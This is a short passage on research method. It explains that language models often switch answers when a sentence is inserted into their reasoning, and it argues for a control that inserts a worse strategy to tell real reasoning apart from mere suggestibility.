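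Researchers can run a similar test on a language model whose reasoning never mentions the better strategy, by inserting a sentence that mentions it. But models often follow inserted suggestions. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice less than 10% of the time. Researchers therefore need a control in which they insert a worse strategy in some runs. If the model adopts the worse strategy just as readily, its switch to the better one shows only that it follows suggestions.
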